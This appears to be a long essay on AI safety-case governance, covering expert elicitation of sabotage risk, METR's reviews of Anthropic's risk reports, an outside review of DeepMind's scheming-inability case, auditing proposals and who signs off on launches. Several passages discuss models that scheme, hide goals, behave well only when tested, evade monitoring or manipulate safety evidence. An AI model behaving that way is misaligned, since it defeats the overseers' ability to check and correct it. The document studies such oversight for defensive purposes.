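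Publishing the first answers was an improvement, although readers can infer from the aside about a clarifying conversation which way to adjust them. Five of 16 people initially said yes or likely for Opus 4.6, and, oddly, about the same share gave a much stronger model at least an even chance. With so few people, this may be luck. It may also mean that employees hold each new model to a higher standard, in which case the survey would be a poor warning system.

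By then the policy's threshold had also changed to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or roughly doubling the pace of AI progress through automation. The survey still asked about one entry-level job. Anthropic said its main reason for judging Mythos Preview to be below the threshold was everyday experience with the model. It called this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It admitted that the basis for such a judgement is hard to make clear to outsiders. The officer may well learn more from daily conversations than from a questionnaire, but nobody can later check what each person told him, or whether they already knew what he thought.

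By August, Anthropic was also citing a scored test of whether its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that month's report, gives scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 62.8 percent for an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research. Conversation can't shift a test score towards the company's position, but somebody still has to judge which score would be dangerous, and that kind of judgement matters more as a model approaches a threshold.

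### A sounder way to ask

Other fields have asked experts to estimate uncertain quantities for decades, and have developed procedures for this known as structured expert elicitation. The oldest well-known one is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In an early trial, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The experts answered questionnaires without meeting, received selected information and reasoning from one another anonymously, and answered again. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360.

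Agreement did not show that the bomb estimates were accurate, because nobody could check them. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, compared studies in which the answers were known. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate first estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

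A newer procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows the experts to talk. Each person estimates privately, discusses the differences with the group and a facilitator, and then privately estimates again. The facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula, so nobody has to reach a consensus. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested it in 2018 by having 76 people forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. The pooled forecasts were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved both pooled and individual forecasts, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

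These results apply only partly to AI. The researchers tested people on questions whose answers arrived within months, but no company can score its staff on catastrophes that have not happened. The procedure can remove misunderstandings and social pressure, but it will not help if everyone in the group shares the same false belief about the model.

A developer could adapt the method with fairly little effort. If it wants to launch a model but is worried that the model might sabotage its systems, it might ask, "What is the probability that, within 12 months of launch, this model will take a seriously harmful action on our systems that our monitoring misses for at least a week?" Before collecting answers, the company should define "seriously harmful" and test the question on a few people who won't take part, to find out whether it is misread. It should also decide beforehand who will answer,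 how it will combine the answers, and what result would be too high, which in this example is 1 percent or more.

Each assessor then writes down an estimate alone, as a percentage of their own choosing. Under the IDEA protocol, they also give the lowest and highest values they consider plausible, which shows whether somebody who writes 0.5 percent also considers 5 percent plausible. Each assessor also records their reasons, the evidence they have seen and how much time they have spent with the model, all of which matter as much as the number. Somebody with no stake in the launch should collect the answers before anyone sees a draft conclusion.

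The facilitator next circulates all the estimates and reasons without names, and the group discusses them. Everybody should explain how they understood the question, including those with low estimates. Senior people should speak last or not attend. The group is trying to find out whether the assessors differ because they read the question differently, know different facts, or weigh the same facts differently. Discussion can resolve differences in how they read the question and should reduce differences in what they know, but differences in how they weigh the facts may well remain.

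Finally, everyone estimates again in private, and the company keeps the estimates from both rounds. Suppose one assessor wrote 4 percent at first and 1 percent after the discussion. She might have changed her answer because a colleague showed her logs of monitoring alerts that she didn't know about, or because a vice-president mentioned the launch date. Only in the first case has she learned something. If the company kept only her second estimate, neither it nor anyone reviewing its safety case could tell which had happened.

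### Six estimates and a threshold of 1 percent

Suppose six assessors complete this process and give final estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 percent. Three are below the 1 percent threshold, one is at it and two are above it. The company must then combine the six estimates into one, which it can do in at least three defensible ways.

The median is 0.75 percent, the midpoint between the two middle estimates, 0.5 and 1. The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by six, is 2.3 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, the company converts each probability into odds, so that 1 percent becomes 1 to 99, multiplies the six odds together, takes the sixth root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives about 0.78 percent. From the same six estimates, the company could report a risk below the threshold by using the median or the geometric mean of odds, or a risk more than twice the threshold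 by using the arithmetic mean.

Changing one estimate shows how differently the rules behave.

| Pooling rule | Original estimates | Highest is 30%, not 10% | Lowest is 0.001%, not 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.78% | 0.97% | 0.36% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 5.6% | 2.3% |

The median is easy to explain and hard to manipulate. An assessor who misplaces a decimal point, or exaggerates to block the launch, barely affects it. The drawback is that an assessor who has found something terrible has just as little effect, and the median would be the same if she had written 90 percent. It can also depend on one assessor near the middle. If the fourth assessor is the one who came down from 4 percent to 1, and nobody else changed their estimate, the median in the first round was 1.25 percent and her revision alone brought it below the threshold.

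The geometric mean of odds takes account of how extreme each estimate is, and it handles new evidence consistently. If a further test leads all six assessors to halve their odds, the pooled odds also halve, whether the company combines the estimates before or after the test. With the arithmetic mean, the two orders give slightly different answers, 1.16 and 1.20 percent. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that pooling by odds also did well in forecasting geopolitical questions, particularly when they then moved the result further from 50 percent to allow for information that the forecasters didn't share.

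That adjustment would be reckless here. Squaring the pooled odds, which is one way to make it, would shrink 0.78 percent to about 0.006 percent. Even without the adjustment, one overconfident optimist can sharply lower the group's figure. An assessor who writes 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent cuts it by more than half, and one who writes zero reduces it to zero, whatever the other five think.

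The argument for the arithmetic mean is that the company doesn't know which assessor is right. If it gives each of the six an equal chance, the probability of the harm is one sixth of 0.1 percent plus one sixth of 0.2 percent and so on, which comes to 2.3 percent. The objection is that one high estimate can dominate the mean, so an employee who wanted to stop a launch could do it by writing down a large number. Here the assessor at 10 percent supplies nearly three quarters of the total, and without her the mean would be 0.76 percent.

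The arithmetic mean seems the best default for a decision about serious harm. A one-in-six chance that the risk is 10 percent ought to worry a company whose limit is 1 percent, and both of the other rules largely hide it. Assessors could exaggerate, but the company can examine their written reasons. The median is probably more useful for tracking how opinion changes from one model to the next, because one new pessimist or optimist won't distort the trend.

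The company can't use a rule to work out why one assessor wrote 10 percent. She may be the only one of the six who has watched the model work with the monitoring switched off, in which case equal weights are wrong and the others should probably move their estimates towards hers. Or she may have counted harmless mistakes as sabotage, which the assessors should have caught in discussion. If the company has looked into this and she still says 10 percent, it can truthfully publish that the median estimate was 0.75 percent, as long as it chose the median before it saw the estimates and doesn't present it as what everyone thinks. It has to decide separately how much of the remaining spread to publish.

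## Reviewing the case inside and outside the company

Once a company has its staff's estimates and a draft of the case, people inside and outside the company who did not write the draft should look for faults in it. Reviewers usually start from the developer's argument, which takes far less time than assessing the model from scratch, but they may overlook whatever the developer overlooked.

Most of the reviews on public record are METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports.

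### What the reviewer judges

In the 2025 pilot, METR judged each of Anthropic's claims separately, asking whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. These judgments can differ for the same claim. For example, METR agreed that there was little risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging safety research, but complained that Anthropic had not explained how it determined the complexity such sabotage would require.

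METR also graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. The final pilot review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones.

METR mostly accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Its main disagreement was that the model might have bad motives simple enough that it never needed to put them into words, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss them. METR considered this unlikely and said the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team likewise accepted the conclusion but not the whole argument.

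### Access and answers

Anthropic gave METR the full text of the pilot report, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its safety thresholds. Soon after METR started, Anthropic also sent it a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review. Outside reviewers can learn from an internal review where insiders see weaknesses, but reading it early makes the two reviews less independent, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence. METR could avoid most of this problem by writing down its own objections before reading the internal review. A few METR staff had also commented informally on earlier drafts of the report, so METR was reviewing a document that its own people had helped improve.

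METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately.

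This is a clever way to use disagreement among staff, but METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one relevant employee in ten knew of an error and would admit it, interviewing one employee at random would reveal it 10 percent of the time, and interviewing ten would reveal it about 65 percent of the time. The checklist answers also remain private.

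METR asked more than two dozen questions about the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and changed its mind on some points after getting the answers. Anthropic had used a model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks but that people had done a basic check of those, and it supplied results from further scans. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that test's result and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other tests.

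Readers of the risk report don't see most of these answers. METR labels some objections as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers learn that the objections existed and that METR is now satisfied, but not always why. If an answer satisfies a reviewer, the company should usually put it in the report.

### What the company may change before publication

A company will want to correct its report after reading the review. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them before publication. The public got a better report but could not see the text that Anthropic had first been ready to defend.

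For Opus 4.6, METR instead published two reviews. The first *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 version of the report, and the second, published under the same title (2026), covers the March 3 revision. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals.

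METR's two major disagreements remained after the revision. It thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, because that evidence came mainly from the small staff survey. In the note accompanying the reviews, METR (2026) recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as originally received.

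METR wrote its second review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report before Anthropic had made the corrections. METR dropped one significant issue, the miscounted survey answer, because it expected Anthropic to fix it. This credited Anthropic with a correction it had not yet made, but METR also published the original review and promised to write another if the final changes affected its opinion.

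Publishing both versions seems clearly better than publishing only the last. From the objections that disappear between them, readers can see what the approver might have signed without a review, and can better judge how much to trust a report that nobody outside the company has checked.

Anthropic has also had power over the reviews. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report on quite different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data.

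| What METR reviewed | What it received | Anthropic's power over the review | Changes Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Full report, internal review, test data, written and spoken answers | Check for confidential information before publication | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
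| February 2026 report, automated research | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | Redaction and veto | None |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | None |
| August 2026 report, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Some redactions, described in the review |

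A company's power to veto publication of a review matters even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get it published. If the company does block a review, the public might never hear about it. Anthropic reduced that risk by letting METR say publicly that the Opus 4.6 review was under way, so people could have asked about the review if it had never appeared. METR said in both spring reviews that it wanted companies to be able to redact future reviews but not block them.

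### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In 2025 and early 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks it reviewed were low or very low, but sometimes for different reasons.

A safety case sometimes has enough separate supports that one can fail. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals made three claims: its training was unlikely to produce such goals, its tests had found none, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, none of these was sufficient alone. METR was unsure whether the model could hide its goals, and this doubt also weakens the test results, because a model that could hide its goals would pass. But Anthropic had also argued that even a model with dangerous goals would struggle to do serious harm, given its limited abilities and the company's monitoring. METR agreed,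 though it found significant issues in that reasoning too.

A reviewer may also have better evidence than the company presented. On the evidence in the February report alone, METR "would likely disagree" that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do that research, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR said that without such evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. A "significant" grade therefore doesn't show that the company's own argument is good enough, since the reviewer may have accepted the conclusion for reasons the company never gave.

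Some of that evidence could exist only because Anthropic had already released the model. METR also said it would have been less confident about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An approver deciding on launch day has no such record, though it may be weak evidence anyway when the harm is rare. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a model will cause about one visible incident a year or none at all. Even the more dangerous model would have about a 93 percent chance of going four weeks without an incident, so four such weeks lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50 to 48 percent. Public use is better evidence of what a model can do, because thousands of people start looking for impressive results to share on the first day.

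After the pilot, Anthropic could fairly say that METR agreed with its conclusion and thought the evidence overall was strong enough to support it. After the February report, it could say that METR agreed the risk was very low, but only if it added that METR found the report's evidence inadequate. Without that qualification, readers would think METR had also accepted Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic could not say after either review that METR had approved a launch, because the models were already on sale. It also could not apply the February verdict to a stronger model, and METR explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview.

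One of METR's objections to the February report became more important later. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dangerously even while people still chose the overall direction. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is more serious than a dispute about reasoning, because the company is meant to use the threshold to decide when to act.

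### Who checks the redactions

A company may have good reasons to leave passages out of a public safety case, but outsiders can't assess those reasons without seeing the passages. Anthropic therefore asks its internal and external reviewers to comment on its redactions. METR considers how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements.

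In the pilot, METR found the redactions small, justified and clearly marked. It asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models, and Anthropic added some of this to the public text. METR also accepted all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but suggested that the label on one, "public safety reasons", should also mention operational security. It thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

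This check covers only passages that somebody wrote and then removed. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published information it had shared with METR privately. The February section on automated research contained no redactions, even though it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic had only summarised. A company can therefore avoid a redaction review by leaving sensitive evidence out of the draft.

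The redactions in November were much larger, and this time they were to METR's own work. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

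METR had also compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An employee who knew the internal data could therefore reasonably have been more worried than the published text justified.

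Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Withholding such a roadmap is a real safety reason, but the redactions also protected the company's business in the month it planned to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. An independent body with access to the full text would judge that better than the company.

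### Six outsiders and a DeepMind safety case

Other reviewers have worked with almost no access. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company claimed that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans and to understand its own situation to do this, and used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

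Six people examined this case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. To avoid groupthink, the reviewers first read the case separately and listed their own concerns. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the case authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion.

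The reviewers praised DeepMind for an unusually clear argument and for publishing its tests. But they could not tell what some of the argument referred to, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might attach to it. The case also covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by about 185,000 Google employees who run Search, Android and Gmail.

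The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. Ordinary oversight missed both errors even though nobody was hiding them, so it could presumably miss deliberate harm on the same scale.

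This is a good objection, but its strength depends on the missing definition of severe harm. The reviewers supplied their own, which counted losses above $1 billion as severe. CrowdStrike meets that threshold, but Knight Capital falls well short. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and it could argue that neither example fits that description.

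The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had listed several possible weaknesses in its own argument, but the reviewers objected that it had not estimated how much risk these left or explained why that risk was acceptable. They also pointed out that the case relies on Gemini lacking abilities that, in many cases, developers are trying to give their models, so DeepMind should have said when the case would no longer hold.

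The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or had written it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if it was a research paper. DeepMind could have settled the question with one sentence stating who had relied on the case and for what. The reviewers also recommend that organisations take responsibility for their safety cases and act as their author.

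The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. But they also had no confidential answers to protect and no company veto to worry about, and readers can check most of their objections against the published case.

### How far to trust a reviewer

External reviewers with more access depend more on the company's honesty. They usually can't tell whether a summary leaves something out, and they know only about the documents somebody mentions. METR's persistence exposed errors in Anthropic's first answers, which is encouraging, but Anthropic had to look for the errors.

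The company also chooses who reviews it. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an external review for the August 2026 report but had not used it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it reviews. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He says an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

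METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models that it also uses for its own research. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and later said that a public report understated what was happening, which counts against the idea that it is captured. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR can publish its criticism, within limits, but can't stop a launch. In the pilot, both Opus 4.6 reviews and its reviews of automated research, METR agreed that the risk was low, so nobody has seen what would happen if it disagreed.

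Internal reviewers depend on the company for their careers and may share its habits of thought. A company can reduce the pressure on them by publishing their review with the report and by ensuring that the report's authors don't manage them. METR asked Anthropic whether employees had used its whistleblowing procedures to complain about the pilot report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. Employees may still have had complaints that they didn't want to make.

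People within a reviewing organisation can also disagree. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team disagreed and was uncertain about some of its November findings, although METR as an organisation concluded that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. "METR agrees", like "Anthropic believes", describes an organisation's position, so readers need to know who formed it and whether anyone dissented.

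### What frontier AI auditing would change

The most detailed proposal for reform comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent experts with secure access to nonpublic information to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to evaluate their practices against relevant standards. (The paper has more than 40 authors, some of them from METR, and a footnote explains that nobody except Miles Brundage necessarily endorses all of it.)

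An auditor would have more freedom than METR had in its earlier reviews. It would choose its own tests and criteria instead of just checking the company's, and would look at the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. It could interview staff and see governance records as well as model internals. With that access, it could ask whether the head of monitoring believed the claim about monitoring and, if she did not, whether anyone had told the approver.

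Brundage and colleagues also propose rules that would make it harder for companies to pick friendly reviewers. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, and people would have to wait before moving between audit roles and the industry. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one. Somebody besides the company's managers and its chosen reviewer would then at least see the missing evidence.

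One proposal for auditing frontier AI developers sets out four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. It recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. The next level, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access and less reliance on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. According to the proposal, the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit would depend partly on the developer's honesty.

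Anthropic has moved some way towards this by giving a METR team the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the step but objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says they would also receive as many documents as an employee does and would spend most of their time keeping up with them. Auditors would therefore have to choose what to read, and a company could help them find its weakest claims by first giving them its own staff's objections.

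## Deciding who approves the case and what the signature covers

After the reviews are finished, someone at the company has to read them alongside the safety case and decide whether to adopt the case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of an internal group, and Google DeepMind leaves the decision to a governance body.

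### The approvers at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Anthropic then collects comments from other staff, and usually from trusted outsiders, and sends the report and comments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.

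Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose the directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Both the board and the Trust receive the internal comments with the report, so an employee's criticism can reach them even if the two approvers rejected it.

The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. The rule is sensible, because "others are doing it anyway" is an easy argument to abuse. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. If the two usual approvers do, they can avoid the extra scrutiny by basing the decision on something else, such as the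 model's benefits.

In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust more power over external review. The Trust can now request a review of all or part of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. Without a request from the Trust, an external review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version omits such information.

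The timing weakens this power. External reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the board and the Trust may well have signed before the reviewers finish. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider the report, but even that would not guarantee that both see the review in time.

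Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of with each launch. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the detailed approval steps apply only to the reports. For launches, the policy only makes the officer responsible for approving "relevant" decisions. Employees who commented on the latest risk report may therefore have had no say in the latest launch.

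Anthropic has no published rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Since the policy requires approval from both, each presumably has a veto. The approvers don't have to answer the staff's comments or explain why they rejected them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety policy from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In August 2026, the company announced that it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

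OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear whether the group sees every decision or only the difficult ones.

OpenAI has gone further for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It didn't ask for safety cases to be compulsory, because it doubted that cases for AI could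 soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

OpenAI has proposed guidelines under which several senior executives should review the safety case for a frontier training run and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Under the guidelines, the executives in charge of the run should answer for its safety case, and their performance reviews should reflect this. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

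| | Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's releases | OpenAI's training runs (guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Internal experts | OpenAI staff | Leaders of the run answer for it |
| Advises | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Guidelines call for dissents and "pre-mortems" |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership | Several senior executives |
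| Oversees or can block | Board and Trust, whose approval is needed if marginal risk plays a major role | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Any one of the executives |
| If the deciders disagree | No stated rule | No rule in the 2026 governance framework | One veto stops the run |

Separate vetoes help most when the people holding them think independently. Suppose each of three executives has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a safety case. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5 percent. If one of them always follows another's lead, it falls to 75 percent, and if all three rely on the same summary, it may be no better than 50 percent. Vetoes also block some sound cases. If each executive has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case, three judging independently will stop it about 27 percent of the time. That seems acceptable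 when a refusal means a few weeks of extra work.

OpenAI's reporting lines make this independence harder to judge. In July 2026 it moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The interim head of safety systems now reports to her. OpenAI's research chief defended the change by saying that safety staff should shape decisions about models earlier and more directly. They may well learn more this way, but a head of safety who reports to a research executive may also find it harder to veto that executive's project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

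Google DeepMind has published less about its approvers. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it can release a model that has reached a danger threshold only after the appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. The same applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. An earlier version mentioned internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response to a warning threshold. The framework doesn't explain how such a body votes or what happens if its advisers disagree.

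### Four things a signature can mean

An approver who signs a safety case might mean that the company followed its procedure, that the document reports the evidence accurately, that she believes the conclusion, or that she accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf.

Any of these can be true without the others. A company might complete every required review and copy every test result correctly, but still reach a false conclusion because the tests were too easy. An executive who thinks the chance of serious harm is 0.5 percent might refuse to release a model because it does little that the current one can't. Another who puts the chance at 2 percent might approve the release because she expects the model to find security flaws before criminals do.

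If the company doesn't say what the signature means, it can let customers assume that its executives believe the model is safe, then claim after an accident that the signature only confirmed that the company had followed its procedure.

The distinction also helps the company handle objections. If an engineer says that a test result in the document is wrong, the approver has no authority to overrule her, and nobody should certify the evidence until someone has checked the result. If she agrees with every fact but thinks the launch isn't worth the risk, the approver can reasonably overrule her, because that decision belongs to the approver.

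Anthropic's policy is clearest that the two approvers accept risk, since they decide what happens once the report has weighed the risks against the benefits. When they find the assessment "adequate", they come close to saying they believe it, but an executive could consider an assessment careful and complete and still suspect that its conclusion is wrong. Anthropic promises that its reports will be "direct, candid, and informative", though no individual has to certify the evidence. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review explicitly doesn't cover whether the outcomes were good.

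OpenAI also concentrates on accepting risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company to documenting why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. The advisory group's recommendations inform this justification. Under the framework, no named person has to certify the evidence or say they believe the conclusion. OpenAI doesn't explain there what happens if the advisory group is divided or leadership rejects its advice, but it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance. Google DeepMind's test of whether a safety case is adequate has the same ambiguity as Anthropic's.

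A company could remove most of this ambiguity with a few sentences above the signature. An approver might write, "I have read the case and both reviews. I believe the chance of serious harm within a year is below 1 percent, and I accept that risk for a release to paying customers until March 1." The head of evaluations could separately certify the test results, and someone outside the project could certify the procedure.

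### The duty holder in British safety law

In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that offshore operators write safety cases, and Britain made them compulsory in 1992. The law requires a "duty holder", usually the company that operates the platform, to prepare the safety case, get the regulator to accept it, and then run the platform as the case describes.

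The duty holder can pay consultants to write the case and contractors to do the work, but it keeps the legal duty. British courts take the same view of health and safety law more generally. In 1996 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of Associated Octel, a chemicals company, after a fire at its plant badly burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank. Octel argued that it did not control how the specialist contractor worked. The judges ruled that repairing the plant was part of Octel's own business, so Octel had to do what was reasonably practicable to make the work safe.

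An AI developer that owned its safety case in this sense could not blame an outside reviewer for missing a flaw. It could not blame its own model either, which may soon matter more. Anthropic expects that AI systems capable of automating research might produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, because the models might have manipulated the evidence. British nuclear regulators already expect a site's operator to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expert staff to judge its contractors' work. An AI company would similarly need people who could find an error in the safety analysis without the help of the model that wrote it.

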